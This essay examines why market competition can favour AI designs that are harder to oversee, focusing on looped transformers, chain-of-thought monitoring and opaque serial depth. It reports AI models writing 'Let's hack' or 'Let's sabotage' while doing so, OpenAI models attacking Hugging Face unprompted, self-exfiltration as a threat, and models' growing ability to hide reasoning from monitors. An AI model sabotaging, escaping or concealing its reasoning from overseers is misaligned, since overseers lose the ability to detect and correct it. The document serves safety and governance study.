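# Why competition can favour riskier AI architectures, and what can counter it

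## The argument in outline, and the terms it needs

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) choose among designs that differ in price, quality and how much harm they are likely to do. Sometimes the design that is cheaper to run, or better at its work, is also more dangerous. If the company that sells it keeps the gain while other people suffer most of the harm, its rivals have a reason to adopt the same design, and the design can take over the market even when every company would have preferred that nobody used it. Pollution follows the same pattern. Researchers in AI safety and AI governance have long worried about a version of this in AI, and since September 2026 they have had a current case to debate, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra.

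In an invented example, two developers (companies or laboratories that train AI models and sell or release them) each offer a system that writes software for hospitals. The first developer's staff can read how their system arrived at each step, so they catch most of its harmful actions before any damage occurs. The second developer's system leaves much less to read, but it costs a third less, so hospitals buy it. Occasionally it does something harmful that nobody spots in time, and patients bear most of the consequences. After a year of falling sales, the first developer switches to the cheaper design.

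Four conditions have to hold for the story to end that way:

1. The riskier design costs less or performs better.
2. Much of its harm falls on people other than the developer and its customers, or comes late, or is very uncertain.
3. Buyers do not reward the safer design enough to make up for its disadvantage.
4. Rivals can copy the riskier design, or match its advantage in some other way.

If the readable system had also been the cheaper one, both developers would have built it out of self-interest, and competition would not have favoured the riskier one. Even when a riskier design gets a developer to market sooner, that matters only if being early pays. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, concede that it may not, because companies that arrive later can build on the leader's research for free and know more about the market when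 they enter it.

Now suppose the second developer had to pay for every injured patient. It would count the injuries as an expense and sell the riskier system only where the gain exceeded the harm. Askell and her co-authors use this point to answer the objection that drug companies also profit from being early, yet do not strip safety out of their products. They think the most plausible reason is that regulation, liability and market forces have put much of the cost of a failure back on the company that caused it. They expect those forces to be weaker for AI. For example, when a court system buys software that estimates whether an accused person is a risk before trial, the accused suffers if the estimate is wrong. A large enough accident could also cost several times what the developer owns, and because the developer can lose no more than it owns, it will give too little weight to such a disaster.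 Delay and uncertainty have the same effect, because the savings come immediately while the accident may come much later or never.

Buyers could still keep the safer design competitive. Hospitals that cared about the difference and could see it would pay the extra third, but they mostly cannot see it. Askell and colleagues compare AI to aviation software, whose safety ordinary customers cannot judge directly, and point out that waiting to see which product fails is a poor method when a failure may be irreversible. Better information would not be enough on its own, because a buyer who knows that the harm will fall on someone else may still take the discount.

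If no rival could reproduce the risky design or its advantage, the developer that had it could still do damage with it. But that developer's restraint would be enough to keep the design off the market, and a company with a long lead could be somewhat cautious without falling behind. Once rivals can match the advantage, restraint by one company achieves much less. Events in late 2026 suggest that AI developers can match each other quickly. On 1 September the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI had built Astra with recurrent depth, a technique that lets a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Willison noted on his weblog (*GLM-5.4*, 2026) that by 23 November the American company Thinking Machines Lab and the Chinese company Z.ai had each released a model that uses the technique. The dates do not show that either company was following OpenAI, since researchers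 had published on related designs in 2025.

### What a language model does, and what it costs

The systems at issue are mostly language models, programs that take in text and predict how it continues. A model splits text into tokens, each a word or part of a word. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer does arithmetic on the numbers it receives and sends the result to the layer above. The model uses the top layer's output to predict the next token, adds that token to the text, and starts again from the first layer.

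Nearly all leading models use the transformer, a 2017 design in which each layer can draw on earlier tokens as well as the current one. The blog Astral Codex Ten estimates that today's most advanced models probably have around 100 layers, though developers do not publish the figure.

A developer pays both to train such a model and to run it. In training, the developer runs a huge amount of text through the model and adjusts the numbers inside it, called weights, until its predictions are good. The developer pays for this before selling anything, and the cost is the same however many people use the model. Running the model costs money every time somebody uses it, and that cost rises with the number of layers the model computes and the number of tokens it produces. A design that reduces the running cost therefore saves money on every request, so the developer can lower its prices or let the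 model work longer for the same price.

Models of similar ability can differ greatly in cost. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026) compares two small models with the same score on the firm's own index of ability. One cost $0.59 per task and the other $3.53. The models differ in many ways, so the gap does not measure the effect of any single design choice, but it shows how much one model can undercut another of equal ability.

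A design that would be attractive to run may still be too expensive to train. In pre-training, the first phase of training, the model learns to predict vast amounts of existing text. An ordinary transformer can learn from all the tokens of a passage at once, but a design that must carry an internal state from each token to the next has to process them in order, which is slow. According to *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, this handicap mattered a great deal while companies spent roughly 100 times as much on pre-training as on the later phases, where the handicap mostly disappears. The announcement of xAI's Grok 4 model seemed to imply about equal spending on the two. A shift in spending can therefore change which design is favoured, even without a technical advance.

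### Why the reasoning is readable

A model can do only a limited amount of computation in one pass through its layers, and hard problems need more. In 2021 and 2022 researchers found that models did better on such problems when users prompted them to write out their reasoning. From 2024 developers trained models to do this at length. The model writes an intermediate result as text, reads it on its next pass through the layers, and continues from there, much as a person does long division on paper. This text is the model's chain of thought.

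Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that a transformer has to pass any sufficiently long sequence of reasoning steps through text at some point, because results from its upper layers can get back to the lower ones only through written tokens. The text could still be unintelligible, since a model could in principle use words as a private code. In practice, models learn from human writing first and go on using words roughly as people do.

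Developers adopted the method to get better answers, not for safety, but it also gave them a legible record of the working. Astral Codex Ten calls it "purely a capabilities play" that happened to be very good for safety. The record is surprisingly candid because developers typically reward only the final answer during training, which puts less pressure on the working to look acceptable. Korbak and colleagues cite models that wrote "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" in the chain of thought while doing just that. Developers now run automated monitors that read the text, flag suspicious passages and can block the action that would follow. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, reports that OpenAI caught misaligned behaviour this way while training a model in 2025. Fortune (2026) lists the practice among the methods companies use to keep AI systems from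 taking unauthorised actions.

Monitors depend on a model's monitorability, which is how well an overseer can tell what the model is doing and why from its reasoning, actions or internal states. For the chain of thought, *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes measuring two aspects, legibility (whether a reader can follow the text) and coverage (whether the text contains the reasoning that led to the answer). A model can do well on one and badly on the other, because a readable chain of thought may omit a step that mattered, and a complete one may be in a shorthand that no one else can read.

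The safety benefit has limits even when both are good. Korbak and colleagues warn that a chain of thought can look harmless while the model does harmful reasoning it doesn't write down, and that some dangerous acts need little reasoning. They still think many of the gravest acts, such as a model secretly copying itself out of its developer's control, would likely take long planning, which is hardest to do without written reasoning.

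All of this depends on written reasoning being the cheapest way to make a model reason at length, which could change. While it is the cheapest, the safer design is also the better product, and developers provide monitorability even if they don't value it. But plain English is not an especially efficient medium for a machine's calculations. A developer that finds a cheaper way to get the same reasoning has the same motive to drop the text as it once had to introduce it. Recurrent depth, which runs some of the layers several times before the model writes the next token, is a step toward reasoning without the text.

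### Architecture, in a wide sense

Engineers use "architecture" to mean the structure of a model's network, including how many layers it has, how they connect, and whether it uses some of them more than once. Here the word also covers how the system runs, especially how far it acts without asking anyone. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes an extreme example in which Z.ai gave its model GLM-5.1 a single instruction, to build a Linux desktop as a web application. The model then repeatedly reviewed its own output and decided what was still missing. Z.ai says it had a working desktop after eight hours, with no further human instruction. A system like this, which takes a sequence of actions towards a goal without a person approving each one, is called an agent. The same model could have stopped for approval after every round, which would have made it slower but easier to correct.

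Network structure and autonomy belong together because both determine how much a person can see or stop, and both can be selling points. They differ in that a customer can often add an approval step to an agent, but hardly any customer can change how a network reasons.

### Underspending on safety and selection among designs

Much of the writing on competition in AI claims that rivalry leads developers to spend less on safety. They test for fewer weeks, hire fewer people to look for faults and release systems before they are sure of them. The system may be the same one they would have built with less competition, but less well checked. A separate claim is that rivalry favours some designs over others, so that a dangerous design becomes more common because it is cheaper or more capable. This is selection, and it can happen without anyone cutting a safety budget, either because developers switch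 to the design with the advantage or because those that keep the safer design lose customers to competitors that use the other one.

The hospital example shows that the two claims are separate. If a law required both developers to spend a fifth of their revenue on testing, the underspending would end, but the hospitals would still buy the system that leaves less to read. Conversely, a whole industry could use one safe, readable design and still spend too little on checking it. Evidence for one claim is therefore poor evidence for the other. For example, a developer could double its safety staff in the same year it adopts a design that is harder to oversee, and staffing figures would not show the change in design.

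The line between design choices and spending blurs in places. Askell and colleagues count a speed limit on self-driving cars among the costs of responsible development, though it is more a design choice than an item of spending. Recurrent depth also has something of both. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* treats the number of repeated passes as a setting that a developer could raise with trivial effort under pressure from competitors. The developer would then choose the design once, but decide again at every release how many passes to use.

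The literature began with the problem of underspending on safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) modelled teams that race to build the first powerful AI and can each give up some safety for a better chance of winning. It found that the danger falls when skimping on safety gains a team little. It therefore suggested directing research towards approaches in which taking risks brings little return, which comes close to the idea of selection. In 2019 Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, recast the problem as one of collective action, in which companies would all be better off if they cooperated but each expects to gain by breaking ranks. The idea of an "alignment tax" goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote in 2017 about the development time that safety would add, and *Pop Culture Alignment Research and Taxes* credits Paul Christiano with popularising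 the term. The EA Forum's *Alignment tax* defines it as the additional cost of making an AI system aligned, meaning that it reliably does what people intend, and records Christiano's division of the possible responses into finding ways to pay the tax and ways to reduce it. Selection among network designs entered the discussion in earnest only with reasoning models. In July 2025 Korbak and colleagues, several of them employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, asked developers to weigh the loss of readable reasoning before going ahead with a new architecture, and to publish their reasons if they released the result.

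## Recurrent depth: a cheaper design that writes down less of its reasoning

The report about Astra's recurrent depth appeared fourteen months after Korbak and colleagues made that request. Several safety researchers saw the news as the start of a slide towards AI whose reasoning nobody can read. Others thought it was fairly ordinary engineering. Outsiders know only roughly what OpenAI did, but they know much more about the technique itself, because universities and other companies have published models that use it, along with measurements of what it saves.

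### One token's path through the loop

In an ordinary transformer, every layer has its own weights, and the numbers representing a token go through each layer once. A looped transformer sends them through some of its layers several times, with the same weights each time, before predicting the next token. Sebastian Raschka, who writes books on building language models, traces the idea to a 2018 paper on the Universal Transformer.

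A good model to follow step by step is Huginn, which Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) describe in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*. It has only eight layers of weights, and it uses them like this:

1. Two opening layers turn the input text into lists of numbers, *e*. The model does this once for each token it writes.
2. A block of four layers takes *e* together with a working state *s*, which starts out as random numbers, and produces a new state. The model feeds the new state back into the same four layers, again with *e*. In symbols, *s*ᵢ = *R*(*e*, *s*ᵢ₋₁), where *R* is the block and *i* counts the passes.
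3. After the last pass, two closing layers turn the final state into a prediction of the next token.

With 32 passes, the text goes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers of computation, although the model stores only eight. The block needs *e* as an input on every pass. Otherwise, the result would depend only on the starting state, and the process would not settle on an answer to the question.

Designs differ in how they repeat layers. Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model from July 2026, runs its whole stack of 22 layers twice. The Loopie models, which Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) present in *Loop the Loopies!*, run each layer twice before moving to the next. With three layers, Nanbeige's order would be 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3 and Loopie's would be 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3. In their tests, Loopie's order did slightly worse than repeating the whole stack early in training, but better after about 1.2 trillion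 tokens. Loopie's order is also easier to spread over many chips, because each chip can finish with a layer before passing the work on.

A looped model writes no text between passes, just as an ordinary transformer writes none between its layers. It still produces a chain of thought one token at a time, like any other reasoning model, and the loop adds computation before each token.

### What the loop saves

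Suppose a model runs a block of 20 layers three times. It is most naturally compared with an ordinary 60-layer network, though comparing it with an ordinary 20-layer network also helps.

| | 20 layers, run once | 20 layers, run three times | 60 layers, run once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers of weights to store | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| Layer computations per token | 20 | 60 | 60 |
| Sets of cached results per token | 20 | 60 | 60 |

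The looped model stores a third of the weights. If each layer held a billion, it would store 20 billion instead of 60 billion and could run on fewer or smaller chips. But it does no less arithmetic, because every token still goes through 60 layer computations, one after another, and during training the developer has to work back through all 60 to adjust the weights. Adding loops to a 20-layer network therefore adds computation. According to *LoopCoder-v2* (2026), each extra loop is another full pass through the repeated block and lengthens the wait for every token accordingly.

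The cache in the table's last row stores some numbers from every layer computation for every token so far, so that the model can reuse them for later tokens instead of repeating the work. In the looped model, layer 1 runs as the 1st, 21st and 41st computations. It receives different numbers and produces different results each time, so the model needs to store as many sets as the 60-layer network does. Raschka reports that the Nanbeige team tried keeping one set for both passes of its two-pass model, which halved the cache but made the model worse. Geiping and colleagues gave Huginn's cache room for only four passes and let later passes overwrite earlier ones, and the model's score on a conversation test did not fall. Some looped designs may therefore be able to use a smaller cache.

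Looping can also save time because a chip can reuse weights it already holds instead of fetching new ones from memory. *Allocating Recurrent Compute in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes a model that repeats one part of each layer while the weights for the next part load. With four repeats, it ran as fast as the version without a loop. The test used a single small board, the KV260, so it is weak evidence about data centres. Having fewer weights also cuts the traffic between chips during training. Geiping and colleagues could fit all of Huginn on each processor, so they didn't have to split the network up.

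The reduction that matters most for oversight would be in written reasoning. Each token a model writes requires a complete pass through the network and takes up space in the cache, so a model that computes more per token might get by with fewer of them. There is little evidence for this so far. Raschka reads the published benchmarks as showing that Astra writes fewer tokens than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at a given accuracy, though not fewer overall. But Sol has the same advantage over its smaller sibling, GPT-5.6 Luna, which uses about 80% more tokens for similar performance, so stronger models may write less whatever their architecture. He also describes an August 2026 paper on a "full-bandwidth transformer", a related design that carries internal state from one token to the next. A small model of this kind wrote shorter reasoning on a set of maths problems without losing accuracy,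 but the effect disappeared after the researchers trained it to follow instructions.

A model stores what it has memorised in its weights, so a model with fewer weights can memorise less. Raschka cites a 2025 study, *Beyond Parameters*, that tested memory and reasoning separately. Repeating layers improved results on multi-step maths problems but left the amount of stored information almost unchanged. A looped model is therefore a poor substitute for a larger one when the task is recalling facts.

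### What the published models achieved

Looped models look best when compared with ordinary models of the same stored size, because they then do several times as much arithmetic. Gao and colleagues argue that a looped model should instead be compared with an ordinary model that takes as much compute to train. Under that rule, a model with 2.6 billion weights that runs four times should be compared with an ordinary model with about 10.4 billion. *Parcae* (Prairie, Novack and colleagues, 2026) is less strict and compares models with the same number of weights and the same training data. *SMELT* (2026), from Tsinghua University, ByteDance and other institutions, compares models with the same number of weights, the same cache size and nearly the same arithmetic per token.

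In the table below, higher test scores are better, while lower perplexity is better because it measures how badly a model predicts text. Loopie is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only a fraction of its weights (the "active" ones) for each token.

| Model | Weights | Loops | Compared with | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | 3.5 billion | 32 on average | its twin without the loop, after the same amount of training text | 9.0% against 1.8% on school maths problems | Geiping and colleagues |
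| Ouro | 1.4 and 2.6 billion | 4 | Qwen3, an ordinary model with 1.7 billion weights | 72.4 (smaller Ouro) against 69.1 on general knowledge | Gao and colleagues |
| Parcae | up to 1.3 billion | 8 | a transformer with equal weights and data | perplexity of 11.42 against 11.95 | Prairie and colleagues |
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 3 billion | 2 | the same design with more loops | small further gains, slower and less stable training | Raschka |
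| Loopie | 20 billion, 2 billion active | 2 | an ordinary model with 30 billion weights and equal training time | higher average over eight tests | Gao and colleagues |
| SMELT | up to 54 billion | 2, middle half of the layers only | an ordinary model with equal arithmetic per token, weights and cache | 6.8 to 18.0% less training arithmetic for the same error | *SMELT* |

With a single pass through its loop, Huginn solved none of the problems in GSM8K, a standard test of school maths. With 32 passes it solved between 35% and 42%, depending on how strictly the answers were marked. But training it took nearly as much computation as training an ordinary model with 32 billion weights. OLMo 2, an ordinary model with 7 billion weights trained on five times as much text, scored above 60% on the same test.

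Huginn was also hard to train. Geiping and colleagues abandoned two earlier runs. In one, the model came to hold the same internal state for every token. In the other, it learned not to use the loop, so 32 passes gave no better predictions than one.

Prairie and colleagues later traced this kind of instability to a single term. In simplified form, each pass computes *h*ₜ₊₁ = *A* *h*ₜ + *B* *e*, where *h* is the state and *A* governs how much of the old state carries over. If *A* can enlarge the state even slightly, the state can grow out of control over many passes, like compound interest. Their design forces *A* to shrink the state a little on every pass. Their model then trained steadily with weight adjustments five times as large as the unmodified design could tolerate. A version with 770 million weights came close to an ordinary transformer with 1.3 billion on a set of language tests.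 The design saves memory but uses more computing power, because it runs the middle third of its layers eight times. By rough arithmetic, that means over three times the layer computations of an ordinary model with the same layers.

Until 2026, studies usually found that a developer with twice the computing power did better to double the size of the model than to run it twice. To reverse that, Gao and colleagues began with an ordinary model of 48 layers and 30 billion weights, halved the number of stored layers and ran each one twice, which left the amount of computation unchanged. Training a network means keeping many intermediate results in memory, and with half the layers there were about half as many to keep. Each chip could therefore process two passages of text at once instead of one, and it ran more efficiently. They used the time this saved to enlarge the network until a training step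 took as long as it had with the original. The finished model, Loopie, has 27 layers, each wider than before. It trailed the ordinary model for the first 600 billion tokens of training and led for the remaining 200 billion. The looped version also came out ahead at four smaller sizes.

Gao and colleagues gave the two models equal time on their own machines, and the looped model did more arithmetic in that time. Some of its lead therefore comes from how chips handle memory, though they saw consistent efficiency gains on several types of chip. *SMELT* matched the arithmetic instead. The group made the network narrower to offset the second pass, then added weights elsewhere to restore the total. The looped design still did better, but by a smaller margin.

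### How much computing power it saves

Kahn (2026), in the Fortune article *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model…*, reports a much higher saving. He writes that looped transformers can match standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power, but he attributes this to "studies" without naming any. A reader of the Loopie paper put its speed gain at about 30%.

The 30% follows from the sizes of the two models. Loopie does 27 × 2 layer computations at a width of 2,304 numbers, the ordinary model does 48 at a width of 2,048, and the arithmetic grows with the square of the width. Loopie therefore does 1.42 times the work in the same time, so each unit of work takes about 30% less time. This figure applies only to training speed in a set-up limited by memory. For the arithmetic itself, the best estimate is the 6.8 to 18.0% in *SMELT*, which kept the use of other resources equal.

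Neither result supports a 50% to 90% reduction in computing power. Reusing a block can reduce the number of stored weights by that much. A block that runs twice needs half the weights of an ordinary network of the same depth, and a block that runs ten times needs a tenth. Kahn may have applied a figure for model size to computing power, but he does not name the studies, so nobody can check this.

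Kahn also says the saving comes on each prompt. In *SMELT*, the looped model does the same arithmetic per token as the model it is compared with, and the gain is a better model for the same money. A developer could turn that into lower prices by selling a smaller model of equal quality, but the measured gain is far too small to allow a price cut of half or more.

A saving of 7 to 18% is worth having on a very large training run, but a developer could make up a gap of that size in other ways, so it is hardly enough by itself to force rivals to copy the design or lose customers. Raschka attributes most of Astra's success to better training methods and data, and thinks The Information overestimated the loop's contribution. If so, other developers are under less pressure to adopt looping than the headlines implied, at least at the loop counts tested on larger models.

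### Counting the steps nobody can read

A network can do thousands of calculations in parallel, but a step that needs the previous step's result has to wait for it. Planning consists largely of such steps, so safety researchers want to know how many a model can take in a row before it has to write something readable. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) of Google DeepMind formally defined this quantity in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation a model can do without an interpretable intermediate step such as written reasoning. They also published a program that calculates an upper limit on this depth for any network.

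*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) explains that an ordinary transformer's opaque serial depth is proportional to its number of layers, if written tokens count as readable and internal states do not. In a looped transformer, every pass through the layers counts. The 20-layer block that runs three times therefore has about the same opaque serial depth as the 60-layer network, and three times that of the 20-layer network that runs once.

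Measured opaque serial depth depends heavily on what counts as readable. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) examines a model that refines a whole passage over many rounds, whereas an ordinary model writes one token after another. Its opaque serial depth is 1.1 times that of the corresponding ordinary model if people can understand what it passes from one round to the next, and 28.6 times if they cannot.

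The same doubt applies to loops, since it might be possible to read something between passes. Huginn was trained with varying numbers of passes, so its closing layers can turn the state after any pass into a prediction of the next token. Geiping and colleagues use this to save computing power by stopping the loop when two successive predictions barely differ. An overseer could record those predictions too, but each is much less informative than a sentence of written reasoning.

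Opaque serial depth is an upper limit on how much reasoning a model could do without writing it down, and a model may use little of it. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) found little evidence of step-by-step reasoning in Huginn's loop on arithmetic problems, though this does not rule it out. Huginn also did significantly better on maths when it could write out its reasoning, so for this model, at least, the loop did not replace written reasoning.

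### The loop count as a dial

A developer fixes an ordinary transformer's depth before training, and making it deeper takes more weights, more memory and another training run. Whoever runs a looped transformer can change its depth by changing one number, the number of passes through the loop. Huginn does 20 layers of computation at four passes, 132 at 32 and 260 at 64, all with the same eight layers of weights. On a set of hard school science questions, its score rose from 23% at four passes, about what guessing would achieve, to 38% at 32.

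Running a model with more loops helps only up to a point. Prairie and colleagues ran their models at up to twice the loop count used in training and found that the gains levelled off near the training count. The error falls towards a floor set by training, following *L*(*T*) = *L*∞ + *Z*e^(−*zT*), where *T* is the number of loops, *L*∞ is the floor, and *Z* and *z* are constants fitted to each model. A developer that trained a model at three loops could not expect much from running it at 300. It would have to train at a higher count, which would cost roughly proportionally more. But a developer that had trained at a high count and was running the model at a low one could raise the number overnight, and customers would have no direct way to see the change.

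Researchers disagree about how many loops are worthwhile. Gao and colleagues found that the benefit was largest at two loops and shrank quickly after that, because a developer could use the same computing power for a larger model or more data. Nanbeige's developers also stopped at two. The biggest looped models with published results therefore loop far less than Huginn did at 3.5 billion weights. Prairie and colleagues got a different answer because they kept the number of weights fixed and asked how to divide a growing budget between more data and more loops. For their smallest model, the best number of loops rose from two to ten as the budget grew 64-fold. A developer with limited memory but plenty of computing power would face the same choice. Gao and colleagues also allow that more loops may be worthwhile where computing power is cheap at the time of use, even if they aren't in training.

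In the designs above, the number of unread steps is limited because the loop ends when the model writes a token, and the next token starts from a fresh state. Geiping and colleagues also tried starting each token from the state that the previous one had ended with, and Huginn then needed one or two fewer passes per token. In such a design, the chain of unread steps continues from one token to the next, so it can grow with the length of the answer. That would be a much bigger departure from today's models than running a block two or three times.

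### What OpenAI has confirmed about Astra

The public story began on 1 September 2026, when The Information reported in *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* that a new technique had improved the model's performance and would make Astra and models like it reveal less of their "thinking".

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied on X that the "depth of the computation graph" in the company's current leading models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". The computation graph is the network of steps from input to output, so his claim is close to one about opaque serial depth, though he did not use the term. He said he wanted to prevent a race into unmonitorability, and he blamed "confused reporting" for starting it. He also wrote that chain-of-thought monitoring is fragile and getting worse, for reasons unrelated to architecture changes, and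 that strengthening it was a central aim of OpenAI's research. According to Kahn, he promised more detail on Astra's architecture later.

OpenAI released Astra about two days after the report, along with a system card, a document describing a new model's tests and risks. Raschka reports that, according to the card, Astra is somewhat less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly in connection with shorter and less informative reasoning. This is consistent with the idea that a model that computes more per token writes less, but equally consistent with Astra being a better model that makes fewer false starts. The card does not establish that looping was the cause.

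OpenAI has thus publicly stated the limit on depth, the fall in monitorability, and its intention to keep the chain of thought useful. It is less clear whether Astra uses the looped design. Kahn writes that Pachocki and several colleagues said the company had limited its use of the design to keep Astra's reasoning legible, which comes close to an admission. Raschka, writing the week after the release, found no official confirmation and treated the report as a rumour, though a highly likely one. He points out that Pachocki's sentence would be just as true of a model with twice as many ordinary layers.

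OpenAI has not said how many loops Astra runs, which layers it repeats, or whether it trained Astra with more loops than it now uses. Outsiders also can't tell exactly what the limit on depth is, because OpenAI has never published the depth of GPT-4.

### A precedent, or just more layers

Before Pachocki replied, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI had apparently crossed one of the industry's few "redlines". Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank in Washington, told Kahn that the design was "potentially reckless". His reason was that in July 2026, after several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face without anyone's instruction, reading the models' chains of thought was one of the few ways investigators could piece together what had happened.

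Several of the experts in Kahn's article worried less about Astra than about what other companies would do next. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work on governance at OpenAI and now runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, told Pachocki that others might go further even if OpenAI did not, and urged him to lead the work on an industry standard. The safety researchers Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris also feared a race towards models with more and more loops. Greenblatt also worried that OpenAI might have trained Astra to use many loops and be limiting it to a few only for now. The researcher Joey Yudelson roughly estimates that a model would need six to eight times as many layers to become twice as good at evading monitors. Extra loops may not help as much as extra layers.

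Raschka sees looping as another way to make a model bigger, with shared weights. Developers have made models deeper for years, and nobody claims that Sol is much less interpretable than Luna just because Luna writes more. He thinks users lose little, because OpenAI has hidden most raw reasoning from them since o1, its first reasoning model. Written reasoning was also never guaranteed to describe everything happening inside a model. He would worry if looped models wrote misleading reasoning more often than other models, but he knows of no strong evidence that they do.

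He is right about any single model of a given depth. Twenty layers run three times allow about as much unread computation as 60 layers run once, so it would be odd to worry about only one of them. But adding depth takes fewer resources in a looped model. A developer who wants to double the depth of an ordinary model has to store and train about twice as many weights. With a loop, the developer can add that depth without storing more weights, and without a new training run if the model was trained for a high loop count. Until now, the resources needed for depth have been part of what kept reasoning in text, and looping reduces them.

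Raschka's comparison of Sol and Luna is also less reassuring than he thinks. If stronger models generally write shorter reasoning, overseers lose information with every generation, whether or not the models use loops. Pachocki's remark about reasons unrelated to architecture may support the same concern, though he did not say what those reasons were.

The critics' argument depends on many loops being worth the money, and most of the evidence so far suggests they aren't. If two loops remain the best use of computing power in the largest models, companies would gain little by racing to add more, and Astra would be one more step in making models deeper. The case for alarm would be much stronger if someone showed that dozens of loops are worthwhile at that scale. Experiments that could show this are expensive, and the companies best able to run them do not have to publish the results.

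### A design that is harder to copy

Developers have a second commercial reason to hide a model's reasoning, which would apply even if looping saved no computing power. A rival can train a cheaper model on the output of a stronger one, a method called distillation. Written reasoning is especially valuable for this because it contains the steps as well as the answer. The US government and American AI companies have accused Chinese companies of distilling leading models and copying their reasoning steps in the process. Kahn notes that a model which obscures part of its chain of thought is harder to distil.

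This gives a developer a reason to hide the reasoning from customers and rivals, but not from its own monitors. It can record the full text and show users only a summary or nothing, much as OpenAI already does. For a company that does this, the loop adds protection only against someone who gets hold of the hidden text anyway, and a rival could still train on the final answers. Kahn gives no example of a loop that stopped an attempt at copying.

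The motive should be stronger for a developer that wants to show its model's reasoning, perhaps because customers ask to see how the model reached an answer. That developer cannot hide the text, but it can choose a design that puts less of the reasoning into it. However, its own monitors would then have less to read too.

Even if rivals cannot copy Astra's reasoning, they can copy the looped design that hides part of it. Public papers describe the method, some with code, and several developers, including ByteDance, released looped models before Astra came out.

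## What a safer design costs, and how the cost can fall

Rivals can copy a looped design, so a great deal depends on how much money, time or performance a developer gives up by choosing the safer one. If the loss is tiny, ordinary caution or a little pressure from customers may keep the safer design in use, but a developer that accepts a large loss alone may not stay in business.

The EA Forum's entry on the alignment tax, an older name for the same idea, describes two extremes. In the first, the safe version costs no more and works just as well, so nobody has a reason to build the unsafe one. In the second, making the system safe removes everything useful about it, so in practice no safe version exists. Most real choices lie between the two. Christiano suggests that, besides accepting the tax, developers can reduce it, either by making existing methods safer or by speeding up work on methods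 that are easier to make safe.

In an invented example, a riskier design saves a developer $5 million a year but adds $20 million a year in expected harm, of which the developer would bear a tenth. The developer adopts it because the $5 million saving exceeds its $2 million share of the harm, though society as a whole is $15 million a year worse off. The developer keeps the safer design only if *C* < *sH*, where *C* is the extra cost of the safer design, *H* is the extra expected harm from the riskier one and *s* is the developer's share of that harm. A law could make the safer design the better choice for the developer by raising *s* above a quarter. If engineers instead cut *C* from $5 million to $1.5 million, the developer and its rivals would keep the safer design without any law.

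### What readable reasoning costs

A developer can often reach the same test score with a large model that reasons briefly or a smaller one that reasons at length. Guan and colleagues at OpenAI compared these options in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025). According to a summary in the business magazine Inc. Russia, OpenAI found that the smaller model sometimes matches the larger one and is easier to monitor, but uses more computing power. For a company that handles millions of requests, longer reasoning means higher bills and slower answers.

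The extra cost of the readable option depends on how the small model compares with the large one in price per token and in number of tokens written. In a hypothetical case where the small model costs a third as much per token, the readable option costs twice as much if the small model writes six times as many tokens, and the same if it writes three times as many. Both ratios shift with each generation of models and chips, so the extra cost can change without anyone working on safety. However, no smaller model can replace the best one when the best one also reasons at length.

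Researchers can also shorten one model's reasoning and measure what is lost. Developers have a commercial reason to shorten it, since every token costs money. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, with a penalty for long reasoning whenever its answer was correct. After 200 training steps, its reasoning on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, had shrunk from an average of 71 sentences to 24. A second AI model rated the reasoning for coverage and legibility on a scale from 0 to 4, and the combined score fell from 3.79 to 3.48.

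Two thirds of the text disappeared and the score dropped by about 8%. Most of the lost text may have been padding, but an average score is a poor guide to safety, because a sentence that reveals a harmful plan may be among those removed. On questions like these, a company that refuses to compress its model's reasoning pays for about three times as many sentences as a rival that compresses. The saving from looping looks small beside that, at 7 to 18% of training arithmetic in the best-controlled comparison, although it applies to training rather than use.

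### Readability falls as ordinary models improve

Giving up looping would be a modest sacrifice for developers, but OpenAI's own research suggests that it would not be enough to keep models' reasoning readable. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026) examines four influences: pre-training, architecture, reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) and training on text that other models wrote. The study, published on 10 November, covers OpenAI's models from GPT-5 to Astra, according to Inc. Russia.

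Pachocki and colleagues did not measure monitorability directly. They used two proxies:

- No-CoT capability is how well a model solves problems when it does not write out a chain of thought (CoT).
- CoT controllability is how well a model can alter its written reasoning on request, for example by leaving out a certain word.

A model that scores high on either proxy is better able to hide something, though it may never do so. They found that lower perplexity (better prediction of text) and some architecture changes improved reasoning without a chain of thought, while reinforcement learning and model-generated data could increase controllability. They call the proxies imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as developers make them more intelligent.

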